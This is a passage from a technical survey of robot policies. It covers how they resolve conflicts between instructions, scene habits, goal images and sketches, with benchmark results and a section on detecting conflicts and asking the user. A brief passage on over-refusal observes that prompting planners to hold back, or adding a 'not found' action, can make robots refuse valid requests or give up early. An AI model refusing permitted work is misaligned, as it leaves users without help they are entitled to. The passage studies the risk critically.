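Ai and colleagues credit the world model's pretraining on images from the web, which helps it turn an instruction into a picture even if no robot has performed the task. A second explanation is that the picture changes the policy's problem to finding the movement that leads from one image to another. The policy has been trained to do this on many tasks, so the movements it usually makes in this particular kitchen may matter less.

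In this test, the picture and the instruction agreed with each other and conflicted with the habit. The result is good evidence that a picture can help a robot follow an instruction in a scene conflict, but it doesn't show whether π0.7 would follow the picture or the instruction in a prompt conflict.

### What the labels changed

The speed, quality and mistake labels let the team train on poor recordings without teaching the robot to work badly. A version of π0.7 without these labels did worse on all four tasks in the comparison, which were two kinds of laundry folding, making espresso and assembling boxes. The gap was largest in successes per hour.

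A second experiment used eight models trained from scratch to fold T-shirts and shorts, four with labels and four without. Within each group, one model each trained on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the recordings. The models with labels kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, but those without labels could get worse.

When the robot runs, the labels contain almost no information about a particular user. The program always requests the highest quality and no mistakes, and it sets the speed label to the 15th percentile of recorded durations for that task, which is faster than most of the demonstrations.

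The program can also increase the labels' influence. While generating a movement, it compares the policy's output with and without them and pushes the result further in the direction of the difference. Up to a constant, the formula corresponds to

π(action | full prompt) × [π(action | full prompt) / π(action | prompt without labels)]^β,

with β set to 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. The larger β is, the more the labels count. The same method could strengthen the picture or the step instruction, since π0.7 has trained without each of them, but Ai and colleagues applied it only to the labels.

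### Independent and derived evidence

The earlier probability formula multiplies the likelihoods of the words and the sketch because both depend on what the user wants. A user's photograph of a particular cup fits this scheme, since someone who wanted another cup would probably have sent another photograph. A drawn picture does not. The world model has no access to the user's goal except through the words, so

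P(picture | goal, words, scene) = P(picture | words, scene).

The right-hand side is the same for every goal and cancels when the probabilities are normalised:

P(goal | words, scene, picture) = P(goal | words, scene).

This is an argument about ideal inference, not a result from experiments with π0.7. It implies that a system treating the drawing as a separate message from the user would count the sentence twice, like the system that counted both typed speech and its transcript. *This&That* differs because the user's gesture also guides the generated video, so the video can contain evidence that the sentence does not.

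A generated image can still help a real policy, which may interpret sentences less well than the world model does. The world model has learned from web data what people use to eat soup, and an image of the gripper holding a spoon passes that knowledge to the policy. The image can also show how to carry out a step. In both cases, it helps the robot make better use of the evidence it already has.

*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this kind of gain can be. They trained a policy that could either predict movements directly or first generate a video of the near future, and tested both modes on simulated two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0.

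| Test scenes | Movements only (%) | Video first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Like the demonstrations | 73.4 | 82.0 |
| New scenes | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| Random changes, such as lighting and clutter | 23.4 | 28.0 |

The video came from the same instruction and camera image as the movements, so it contained no new evidence about the goal. Some of the gain in familiar scenes may be due to training, because only half of the policy's training examples used the movements-only mode. A separate policy that never used future video to choose its movements scored 76.3% in familiar scenes and 46.4% in new ones, so divided training doesn't explain the gain from video in the new scenes.

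### Which cup?

The disadvantage of a picture derived from an instruction is that it can hide an ambiguity. Suppose a white mug and a blue plastic cup stand beside a tray, and the user says "put the cup on the tray". The sentence can leave open which one to move, but an ordinary picture of the finished step has to show a particular one on the tray, so the world model selects one even though the user did not. This is an argument based on an invented example.

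If the user is equally likely to want either cup and the world model happens to draw the mug, the probability that the mug is the right choice is still only 0.5. But a user would be nine times as likely to send that picture if they wanted the mug than if they wanted the other cup. If the policy treats the generated picture as if it came from the user, it will give the mug a probability of 0.9. Entropy then falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, although the picture adds no information about which cup the user wants.

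The world model's bias towards one cup could also match how people use the word. Suppose people who say "cup" in this kitchen mean the mug 70% of the time, and the world model draws the mug 70% of the time. If the robot follows each drawing, it chooses correctly in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, whereas always choosing the mug would be correct in 70%. Sampling one picture makes the choice random even when one cup is more likely, unless the world model draws that cup almost every time.

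π0.7 also replaces its pictures at least every four seconds. If the choices were independent, two pictures in a row would show different cups 42% of the time. In practice the new picture starts from the current camera images, and a gripper already close to the mug would probably make the mug more likely.

If the user could check the picture before the robot acted, as with MolmoAct's predicted path, their approval of the mug would be new evidence of what they wanted. A user who wanted the plastic cup would probably have objected.

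### HumanWAM-Goal: a goal image beside the instruction

The main policy in *Open-HumanWAM*, HumanWAM-Goal (November 2026), has a separate input for a goal image. It is a world-action model, meaning it generates future video and robot movements together. Each prediction covers 12 video frames and 48 movements, or 1.6 seconds on the team's robot.

During the main training, every goal image is a later frame from the same recording. It comes from two to eight seconds ahead in 40% of examples, from the end of the recording in 20%, and from the end of an upcoming step in 20%. The remaining 20% have no goal image.

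Ma and colleagues tested the policy on a real robot with 20 tasks, ten runs each, without any demonstrations of those tasks. Success averaged 20.0% for a version trained only on robot recordings and 30.5% after the team added 45,938 hours of human video. Every task used the same instruction, "Complete the task shown in the goal image", so the policy had to identify the task from the picture. These pictures came from real demonstrations and were independent evidence of the goal. The results show that the policy can sometimes take a whole goal from a picture, but they don't show what a more specific instruction would add.

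Other trials changed only the goal image. In the same scene, the robot put a bottle in front of a green block or on top of a purple one, depending on the picture. After further training on particular tasks, it also switched which bin it used for each of two kinds of toy, and followed goal images that contained human hands. Ma and colleagues present these runs as examples, without success rates.

RoboTwin has no goal images of its own, so an image model called GPT Image 2.5 generated them from the first camera image, the instruction and a description of the required final state. People wrote a description for each of the 50 tasks, and a language model adapted it to each scene. Some instructions mention only the first part of a task, such as grabbing a block that the robot should then pass to its other hand and put down. The goal images could therefore include information missing from the instruction,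 because people had supplied it in the descriptions.

With these pictures, HumanWAM-Goal succeeded 13.9% of the time before any RoboTwin training, compared with 1.1% for π0.5. After training on the tasks, its best version scored 92.7% in standard scenes and 84.6% in varied ones. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of the goal image, since the policies also differ in training data and in how they represent movements.

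If a noun in an instruction was ambiguous, the language model had to select the object that best matched the instruction. If an instruction contradicted the task description, the drawing process was not supposed to override it silently, and the conflict had to be reviewed before the image model drew anything. Ma and colleagues don't say how often either situation arose.

The team reports that a separate model checked 7,032 new goal images for the evaluation. It passed 90.7% on the first attempt, rejected 7.7% and was uncertain about 1.6%. It rejected some images for duplicated objects or impossible robot arms rather than wrong targets, so the rate of misread instructions was probably lower than 7.7%. The team had the rejected and uncertain images redrawn until they passed a somewhat looser standard. This made sense for the benchmark, but it also removed the images that could have shown what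 the policy does with a wrong goal.

### Dynin-Robotics: a policy that predicts its own goal

*Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to predict both the goal image and the movements, whereas π0.7 relies on a separate world model. The network represents words, images and movements as tokens and learns to fill in hidden ones. By default, it first predicts an image of the final scene from the first camera image and the instruction. It then predicts the next movements from the current camera image, the instruction and the predicted goal image.

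This design may add less knowledge than π0.7's, because the same network interprets the sentence both times. Predicting the goal first could still help by dividing a hard problem into two easier ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested goal prediction on two simulated tasks, choosing a fruit and inserting a flower. It improved success with reworded instructions when the network also predicted the next camera image together with the movements, but the benefit depended on how they combined these predictions. Their network also used predicted goals when it averaged 98.1% on LIBERO, but that score alone doesn't measure how much the goals contributed.

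An early mistake could last longer than with π0.7, since Dynin-Robotics predicts the goal from the first camera image. One optional mode even uses that goal to check the robot's movements. For each candidate movement, the network calculates

E = −average log P(goal-image token | current image, instruction, candidate movement),

and it favours candidates with a low E, provided that they are also reasonably probable under the policy. If the predicted goal shows the plastic cup and the user wanted the mug, this check would tend to favour movements towards the plastic cup. Agreement between the movement and the picture is weak evidence that either is right when both come from one reading of the sentence.

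Predicting images also doesn't guarantee that a policy uses the instruction. Lee, Kim and colleagues replaced the instructions for the same two tasks with random strings. Success for π0.5 fell by 16 points on inserting a flower and by 30 points on choosing a fruit. Success for Mimic-Video, a policy that bases its movements on a video model, rose by 10 and 2 points, so it had apparently made little use of the words in those tasks.

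### Supplying the wrong picture

The researchers did not deliberately pair a clear instruction with a picture of a different goal in any of these experiments. π0.7 would suit such a test, because an experimenter can replace the generated picture with a real one. The robot could receive "pick up the mug" with a frame from a recording in which it lifts the plastic cup. The frame would have to come from the same table, so that an unfamiliar background didn't affect the result. π0.7 might well follow the picture, for the same reason that MolmoAct might favour a drawn path over the words. But its practice with imperfect generated pictures could lead it to favour the instruction instead.

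A second test would check the argument about the ambiguous cup. The experimenter would ask for "the cup" many times, varying the positions of the two cups, and record which one the world model drew and which one the robot touched first. Runs without pictures would show which cup the policy tends to choose on its own. If the robot followed the picture even when it showed the other cup, the picture would be determining a choice that the user had left open.

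## Which signal wins when the instruction conflicts with another cue

Since 2025, researchers have often tested what a robot policy does when a clear instruction conflicts with what usually happens in the scene. These tests don't cover conflicts within the prompt, such as a sentence that contradicts a sketch.

Experimenters can test conflicts within a prompt the same way they test conflicts between an instruction and the scene, by keeping one signal fixed, changing the other, and recording which goal the robot achieves. The explanations may also apply, because a policy could ignore a sketch that always repeats the sentence for the same reason that it ignores a sentence that always repeats the scene. The percentages don't apply, partly because a robot needs its camera images to move at all, so it can't learn to ignore them as it could ignore a sketch. Also, when an instruction conflicts with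 the scene, the instruction is the right one to follow because only it comes from the user, but this doesn't settle a conflict between a sentence and a sketch that both come from the user.

### Swapping the instruction in a fixed scene

Xie and Alanwar swapped instructions between LIBERO tasks that were possible in the same scene. Their program checked the goal conditions of every task and recorded whichever one the robot completed first. This distinguishes a robot that did the scene's usual task from one that completed none of the tasks.

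In LIBERO-Goal, only the instruction identifies the task, while in LIBERO-Object the layout also identifies it. When the instruction asked for a new task, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a revised fine-tuning recipe, completed that task in 97% of LIBERO-Goal runs. In LIBERO-Object, it completed the new task in 0 to 1% of runs and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%, although the requested object was in view.

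In LIBERO-Goal, success at the new task fell to 74% when the instruction contained only its content words, to 67% when 30% of the words were deleted, and to between 10 and 13% with gibberish or no text. With unreadable text, the robot did a default task, such as turning on the stove, and these runs counted as successes only when that was the requested task. In LIBERO-Object, gibberish made almost no difference.

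Those results came from separately trained versions of the policy. A single version trained on all the LIBERO sets followed the new instruction 98% of the time in LIBERO-Goal and 0% in LIBERO-Object. If it had learned to follow instructions in general, it should have done well in both, so it had apparently learned to use the instruction only in scenes where the instruction was necessary.

However, training had included all ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal scene, so a swapped instruction there still named a task the policy had practised. The 97% therefore doesn't show that language can overcome a habit. Only the LIBERO-Object swaps create a real conflict between the instruction and the scene.

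π0.5 also obeyed 97% of the new instructions in LIBERO-Goal, but it behaved differently in LIBERO-Object:

| Task completed after the swap in LIBERO-Object | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The instructed task | 0–1 | 28 |
| The scene's usual task | 97–100 | 30 |
| Neither | 3 or less | 42 |

The instruction had enough influence on π0.5 to disrupt the usual task, but often not enough to get the new one done.

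In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also changed the requested object in LIBERO-Object scenes, and found that π0.5 followed the new instruction less often. Their version completed the new task in 11.5% of runs and the usual one in 69.5%. GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models completed the new task in at most 1.3% of runs. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded with the requested object in 5.8% of runs and with the usual one in 74.2%. The 28% therefore describes the fine-tuned version that Xie and Alanwar downloaded, and may not hold for π0.5 in general.

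### The coloured tag

The contrast between the two sets of scenes suggests that a policy neglects an instruction that adds no information during training. Xie and Alanwar tried to cause this neglect. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations and painted a small coloured square in the corner of every image from the main camera. Each of the ten colours stood for one task, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. They also trained a control policy on the same demonstrations without the squares.

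The first policy hardly learned to use the square. When the square and the sentence indicated different tasks, it completed the sentence's task 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the control policy. If redundancy alone caused neglect, the first policy should have relied less on the sentence. With unreadable text, it completed the square's task in 7 to 8% of runs, only slightly more often than the control policy completed the scene's task (3 to 6%).

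Xie and Alanwar attribute this to what the network had already learned. Training adjusts a network in response to its remaining errors. OpenVLA had already learned to use instructions, so it could soon predict the recorded actions from the instruction, which left few errors that the square could help correct. In LIBERO-Object, the layout has the advantage because the image encoder already represents it. They compare this with the Stroop effect, in which the printed word "red" slows down a fluent reader who has to name the green ink, but not a child who can't yet read.

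When either of two cues would be enough, a policy may adopt the one it can use sooner, and the other then adds too little for the policy to learn it. This explanation was proposed after the experiment failed to produce the expected result, and it rests on results from one kind of tag, a square that covered less than 2% of the image. The fine-tuning also changed only a small set of added weights. A more prominent cue might have worked.

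Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found that policies can learn an irrelevant visual cue. They trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each seen from its own camera position, then swapped the positions. Some policies reached for the bowl paired with that viewpoint in training instead of the one named in the instruction. SmolVLA, a small VLA, did not. When the team replaced SmolVLA's pretrained image-and-text model with others and trained them on the same recordings, the viewpoint generally had more influence, most of all with PaliGemma, the model that π0 uses. A new viewpoint changes the whole image, which may make it harder to ignore than a square in the corner.

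*LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an ordinary vision-language-action model (VLA) depended on the image when the instruction specified a direction, such as lowering an object or moving it to the left. The robot moved in roughly the right direction in 98% of cases with the matching image, 63% without an image, and 35% with an image from a recording of the opposite movement. Random choice would give 50%, so the conflicting image was steering the robot away from the instruction.

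Lin and colleagues then cut existing recordings into 33,000 short movements and pretrained a policy on the instructions and movements without images. When they mixed this with ordinary pretraining, average success was 83.3% on real-robot tasks, 45 points higher than without pretraining, and 87.5% on simulated MetaWorld tasks, 17.8 points higher. The instruction and the scene agreed in those tasks, so the gains don't show how often the policy would follow the instruction when the two conflict.

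### Separating the habit from the instruction

Several remedies start from the same factorisation:

p(action | scene, instruction) = p(action | scene) × p(instruction | action, scene) / p(instruction | scene).

The first factor, the habit, is what the robot usually does in this scene. The fraction measures how much more probable the instruction becomes once the action is known. This is Bayes' rule again, with the habit as the prior.

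*LangForce* uses it to explain why a policy stops using instructions. If every recording of a scene has the same instruction, that instruction is certain from the scene alone. The fraction is then 1, and only the habit remains. More generally,

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene).

The left side is the average information that the action and the instruction give about each other once the scene is known. It can't exceed the uncertainty that the scene leaves about the instruction. If the scene fully determines the instruction, the policy can imitate the actions equally well without using the instruction.

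The *LangForce* experiments are consistent with this. On the simulated household tasks, training without instructions lowered the policy's score by only about three points. In LIBERO-Object, the scores were 99.6% without instructions and 98.8% with them. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't determine the task, the scores were 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

*LangForce* adds a term to the training objective that rewards a large value of

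log p(instruction | action, scene) − log p(instruction | scene),

which is the logarithm of the fraction. To estimate it, the network processes each example twice, once with the sentence hidden from the tokens that guide the movement and once with it visible. This raised average success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. About two of those 11 points came from adding the tokens, without the new objective.

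A real-robot test with four vegetables is more relevant to conflict because the team recorded all four tasks in the same scene, so the robot needed the instruction to choose between them. Success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%.

The inequality limits this remedy too. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a new objective can't recover a distinction that the recordings don't contain. *LangForce* recommends collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible.

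### Amplifying the instruction

Another approach increases the instruction's influence while the robot is running, without changing the trained policy. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *When Vision Overrides Language* and tested it on the 50 tasks of LIBERO-CF, their benchmark of scene conflicts.

Their method amplifies the instruction the way π0.7 amplifies its labels, by raising the fraction in the factorisation to a power ω. As an invented example, suppose the scene alone gives the usual bowl a probability of 0.95 and another bowl 0.05, and asking for the other bowl raises its probability only to 0.30. The instruction has made that bowl six times as probable, but the robot will still usually pick the wrong one. With ω = 1.5, the requested bowl's probability becomes 0.55, and with ω = 3 it becomes 0.97. If the instruction did not change the probabilities, the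 fraction would be 1 and no value of ω would help.

The real system applies the same idea to movements instead of probabilities:

a = a_scene + ω (a_instruction − a_scene),

where a_scene is the movement predicted without the instruction and a_instruction is the one predicted with it. If the instruction shifts the gripper's target by 20 cm, ω = 1.5 shifts it by 30 cm. That may take the gripper to the right object, but a larger ω can overshoot, and Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made the robot less accurate.

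They tried two ways of getting a_scene. The simpler one omits the instruction from the policy's prompt, and the other trains a second policy on images and movements alone. The table gives averages over the four parts of LIBERO-CF, in per cent.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
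| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5, guided without extra training | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5, guided by a second policy | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Even the best version of π0.5 did the usual task more often than the requested one. Guidance from a second policy raised OpenVLA-OFT's success only from 0.4% to 2.1%, as one would expect if the instruction had little effect for the guidance to amplify. Some of the requested tasks involved objects or movements that the policies had not practised in LIBERO, so low success doesn't always mean that a policy ignored the instruction.

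Removing the scene's usual target from one group of tasks gave more direct evidence that this object attracts the robot. Averaged over the three unguided policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and task success from 20% to 40%. Having one fewer object to choose from may explain part of these increases.

On a real robot, guidance raised contact with the requested object by an average of 9.4 points and task success by 17.2 points. It also increased π0.5's planning time for each group of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

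### An instruction that retrieves the wrong place

The instruction itself can trigger a habit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that some policies respond to an object's name by reaching for the place where it stood in training, even when it is visible somewhere else. Amplifying the instruction assumes that the habit comes from the scene and that the sentence directs the robot to the right object, which is not true of these policies.

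They tested six VLAs in five LIBERO-Object scenes by requesting a different object from the usual one and recording where the gripper first closed.

| Policy | Runs | At the usual object's place | At the requested object's old place | On the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
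| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

In the remaining runs, the gripper closed elsewhere. OpenVLA-OFT ignored the new instruction, while π0 responded to it almost every time but went to the wrong place. A test that checked only whether the movement changed with the instruction would therefore wrongly count π0 as following it. Similar misdirected reaches might also explain some of the runs in which Xie and Alanwar's π0.5 completed neither task.

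*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 381 runs of π0.5 with changed instructions and scenes. In 69% of runs, the robot did the original task, another task from training, or a mixture of familiar movements. It at least approximately met the changed requirement in 27%, and its movement was incoherent in only 4%. In nine runs, the team swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly. Each time, the robot still used vision to adjust for the shift, but it reached for the object that was now near the named object's old location.

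Zhang and colleagues traced the problem in π0.5 to two routes by which the instruction affects the movement. In the indirect route, image tokens draw on the instruction, and action tokens then draw on the image tokens. This helps the policy find the named object in the current image. In the direct route, action tokens draw on the instruction itself, which seems to retrieve a familiar place.

To separate the effects of the direct and indirect routes, the team moved the requested object and blocked one route at a time. The unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. It reached the object in 64 runs with the direct route blocked and in none with the indirect route blocked. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route had almost no effect, and the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 runs. Both routes normally lead to the same place, so ordinary tests don't reveal that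 they would lead to different places if the object moved.

The remedy strengthens one route and weakens the other. If v is π0.5's normal adjustment at each step of removing noise, v_image is the part of it that disappears when the indirect route is blocked, and v_direct is the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked, the new adjustment is

v + 5 v_image − v_direct.

This raised the rate of reaching the target from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success from 16.6% to 40.8% in LIBERO-PRO's version of LIBERO-Object with moved objects. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

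Amplifying the whole instruction did not have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method developed by Fang's team, the average rate of correct reaches across three groups of moved-object tests fell from 62.6% to 61.1%. For a tin of alphabet soup, correct reaches fell from 21 out of 50 runs to 5. Most of the wrong reaches went to the butter, which now stood where the soup had been. The method had strengthened the response to the word "soup", including its learned association with the soup's old position.

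### Why consistent training leaves the outcome open

The policies in these tests succeed on ordinary tasks but differ in what they do when cues conflict. As noted earlier, this may be because many ways of weighting the cues fit training examples in which the cues always agree.

A simple model makes this precise for prompts. Suppose that a policy reads one target position from the sentence and another from the sketch, and aims for

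x = w · x_sentence + (1 − w) · x_sketch.

If the two positions are the same in every training example, w makes no difference to x, so training gives no reason to change w. When a user later gives a sentence and a sketch that indicate places 30 cm apart, the robot might go to either place or anywhere in between, depending on the initial value of w.

A real network has no single number w, but the same reasoning applies. The imitation objective adds up errors over the combinations of scene and instruction in the recordings, so a combination that never occurs contributes nothing. In the factorisation, a never-recorded instruction makes the numerator and denominator of the fraction both zero, leaving it undefined. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for the method that π0.5 uses to generate movements. If each instruction always comes with nearly the same movement, a policy that looks up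 the movement by instruction can fit the recordings just as well as one that finds the object.

On this view, a policy's behaviour when cues conflict is a by-product of its pretraining, its design and the order in which it learns to use each cue, not a rule that someone chose. In the guidance method, engineers did choose how much the instruction should count by setting ω, but only after training.

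Two predictions follow from this argument. One is that policies trained on the same recordings can still behave differently in a conflict. Results from Gerigk and colleagues support this, since changing SmolVLA's pretrained model changed how strongly the policy followed the viewpoint. A stricter test would train the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, to measure how much its behaviour in conflicts varies by chance.

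The other prediction is that examples in which the cues come apart should change the behaviour. Fang and colleagues gave a real robot 20 demonstrations of each usual task and up to two of each unusual one. Their results for four unusual tasks add up as follows:

| Demonstrations of each unusual task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
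| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations helped more than guidance alone. They also gave the robot practice at the movements, so the improvement isn't due only to better instruction following.

Chen and colleagues controlled for the amount of data by training each policy on 400 demonstrations, then compared the policies on a real arm. The standard policy succeeded in 3 of 40 runs with objects in unfamiliar positions. A policy whose training paired the same instruction with different layouts, and therefore with different movements, succeeded in 35 of 40. The scene must also make the right movement clear. In an earlier attempt in simulation, the team mirrored scenes from front to back, but the two versions looked too similar for the policy to tell which movement was needed, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

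More data of the same kind may not help. *RoboFollow* (2026), a benchmark in which the robot always needs the instruction, varied the number of demonstrations, the wording and the length of training. Performance still fell sharply after small changes to the scene or the meaning of the instruction. The experiments did not include more varied layouts in training.

Hiding one cue at random during training is not a substitute for training on examples in which cues conflict. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with some of the instructions hidden and used the resulting model for guidance. In one part of LIBERO-CF, contact with the requested object fell from 39.3% with the ordinary policy to 9.5%. When the scene already identifies the task, hiding the instruction trains the policy to act without it.

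The most serious objection to the argument is that training may constrain the weighting more than the simple model implies. A network makes errors in reading the user's messages even when the messages agree. If those errors are independent, the value of w that minimises the average squared error is the reliability weighting that Ernst and Banks found in people. Training only on messages that agree could therefore produce this weighting without anyone choosing it.

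Xie and Alanwar asked six vision-language models, which were not robot policies, to estimate a marker's position on a ruled line. Each model received a picture with varying blur and a sentence that gave the position as a number or a range. This test is closer to a prompt conflict than the robot tests are, because both inputs describe the same thing. When the two disagreed slightly, all six models tended to give the picture more weight in the conditions where an ideal observer would.

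But the models' weights changed only 11 to 82% as much as the ideal observer's, and 39 to 78% of a model's answers repeated the midpoint of the range in the sentence. The two cues also differed by no more than a tenth of the line's length. A weighting that works for small errors around one target doesn't determine what to do when the sentence and the sketch indicate different objects.

Reliability can't explain the robot results either. OpenVLA-OFT followed the clear instructions in LIBERO-Goal almost perfectly, but equally clear instructions had almost no effect in LIBERO-Object. So training on consistent prompts might determine how a policy combines a sentence with a sketch that is a centimetre off, but not what it does when the sentence names the mug and the sketch shows the bowl.

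## Detecting contradictory prompts and asking the user

If the verbal instruction is "near the pear" and the sketch shows the apple by the left orange, training on prompts that agree may not determine what the robot does. A designer can choose a rule instead. The main options are to always follow one modality, weight each message by its reliability, stop, or ask the user.

A fixed priority is predictable, so a user who knows that the robot always follows the sketch can correct it by drawing again. But the robot goes to the wrong place whenever the favoured input is wrong. Suppose people name the wrong fruit in 2% of prompts and independently draw the wrong spot in 8% (both rates are invented). Among prompts with exactly one of these errors, the sketch is wrong 81% of the time, so even the better rule, following the words, fails in 19% of these conflicts.

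Weighting prompts by reliability works best when they describe the same target with small differences. If they describe different targets, weighting can produce a compromise that the user didn't want.

Stopping is best when the request is impossible or a mistake would be dangerous. But it delays the task, and a robot can stop too readily. *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark in which some instructions mention an object that isn't there, found that simply adding a "not found" action could make the robot give up too early.

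Asking the user works best when they can answer quickly and a mistake would have serious consequences. It fails if the user has left the room, or if the robot asks so often that the user would rather do the task themselves.

### Carrying on with an impossible request

Most VLAs have no procedure for stopping or asking. ConflictVLA-Bench (Hou et al., September 2026) measured what eight of them (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.7, VLA-JEPA and UniVLA) did when a request could not be satisfied. It altered LIBERO instructions to create 1,413 conflicts, and compared each run with one in which the same model received the valid instruction from the same starting position.

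The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column shows how often the robot completed the original task even though the altered instruction contained no valid request.

| Conflict | What the robot has to check | Success with valid instruction (%) | Original task completed despite conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction contradicts itself | Words only | 90.5 | 69.9 |
| A named object is missing | Words and camera image | 89.8 | 64.3 |
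| A described arrangement is false | Words and camera image | 89.7 | 51.0 |
| The action is physically impossible | Words, camera image and how objects behave | 91.6 | 46.6 |

Three of the four families therefore involve more than one modality, but all three compare the user's words with the scene rather than with a sketch or photograph the user provides.

Of the four families, contradictory instructions had the least effect. π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of runs with contradictory instructions and 95.0% with valid ones. Across all four families, π0.5's completion rate fell from 94.5% to 77.2%, while OpenVLA's fell from 78.7% to 22.5%.

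A robot can fail because it has stopped pursuing the task or because it fumbles the grasp, so OpenVLA's larger drop doesn't mean that it noticed more of the conflicts. To distinguish the two, Hou and colleagues looked at runs that failed even though the same model had succeeded with the valid instruction. Depending on the model, the gripper still came, on average, 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as in the successful runs, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. The results varied widely, so some runs may have involved hesitation, but many looked like failed attempts at the original task.

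The team also tried telling the models to check the premises first and hold back if they found a conflict, but this did not reliably help. With π0-FAST, completion of the original task under conflict fell by 20.8 points, but success with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points because the extra text disrupted the policy in general. OpenVLA showed the same pattern, with drops of 5.4 and 20.2 points. The other models changed less or in the wrong direction.

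A similar reminder worked much better on models that plan in words. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave such planners a picture and an instruction that they should not carry out as given, such as "Give me the red wooden block without touching it". The best model held back on 39.0% of the 6,069 instructions, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, on only 16.5%. With better prompting, the Gemini model reached 93.6%. But the planners should have held back on every instruction in this benchmark, so the score doesn't show how often the same prompting would make the model refuse a valid request.

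### Two good places and a bad midpoint

Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *CompCPZ*, used a request that isn't contradictory, "place the cup near the red plate or the blue plate", to study the danger of averaging. Either plate will do, but a system that represents the request as one connected region may aim for the centre of that region. The arm then reaches its target accurately but leaves the cup between the plates, near neither.

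Their system, CompCPZ, keeps the two places separate. A language model splits the instruction into simple conditions, such as "near the red plate" or "avoid the rug", joined by "and", "or" and "not". The program turns each condition into a region of space, with a safety margin for errors in locating the objects. It then combines the regions:

"A and B" → A ∩ B, "A or B" → A ∪ B, "not A" → everything outside A.

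For the two plates, the result is a region in two pieces. The robot heads for the centre of the nearer piece and can switch to the other if the nearer one becomes blocked.

The paper also proves that more training can't fix a representation with too few pieces. Suppose the acceptable areas around the plates are 30 cm apart. Any connected region that contains both must include a point at least 15 cm from each. In general, for a gap of η, this distance is at least η/2.

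In simulation, CompCPZ put the gripper in an acceptable place in 100% of runs with plain "or" instructions. A comparison method that aimed for the centre of a box around all the targets did so in 13%. The gap was smaller across the full test of 18 kinds of task, which also included single-target requests. CompCPZ succeeded in 3,367 of 3,600 runs, or 94%, and the paper's run-by-run comparison implies about 41% for the box method.

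In further tests with a four-legged robot, the robot reached an acceptable place in all 12 runs with CompCPZ. With the box method, it failed in all 12 and went onto a forbidden rug three times. A method that always followed the first option succeeded in 7 of 12 runs and failed every time that option was blocked.

These results show that averaging fails, but they are weak evidence that current VLAs average. The box method aims for the middle by design. OpenVLA was not trained on these tasks. It ended in an acceptable place in 30.8% of runs and completed none of the tasks, so it may have missed for reasons other than averaging.

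Keeping the goals separate also only partly resolves a conflict between prompts. If an instruction joins two goals with "or", the robot can go to whichever plate is nearer. But when a sketch and a sentence disagree, the user probably wants only one of the two places, and distance is weak evidence of which.

### From a list of options to a question

A robot that tracks several possible goals can ask which one the user wants, but it is hard to decide when the less likely goals are still likely enough to justify a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which makes this decision using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a known error rate. Several later systems build on KnowNo or use it for comparison.

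KnowNo has a language model list up to four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and asks the model for a probability for each. Before using the robot, the team collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the correct option in each. Every example then gets a score,

s = 1 − P(correct option),

which is high when the model gave the correct option a low probability. For a target error rate ε and N examples, the method sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one remains, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks.

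With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. Suppose q is 0.90, which makes the threshold 0.10. In the example with the poor microphone, the beliefs were 0.50 for the left orange, 0.07 for the right one and 0.43 for the pear. The left orange and the pear pass the threshold, so the robot asks which of them the user meant.

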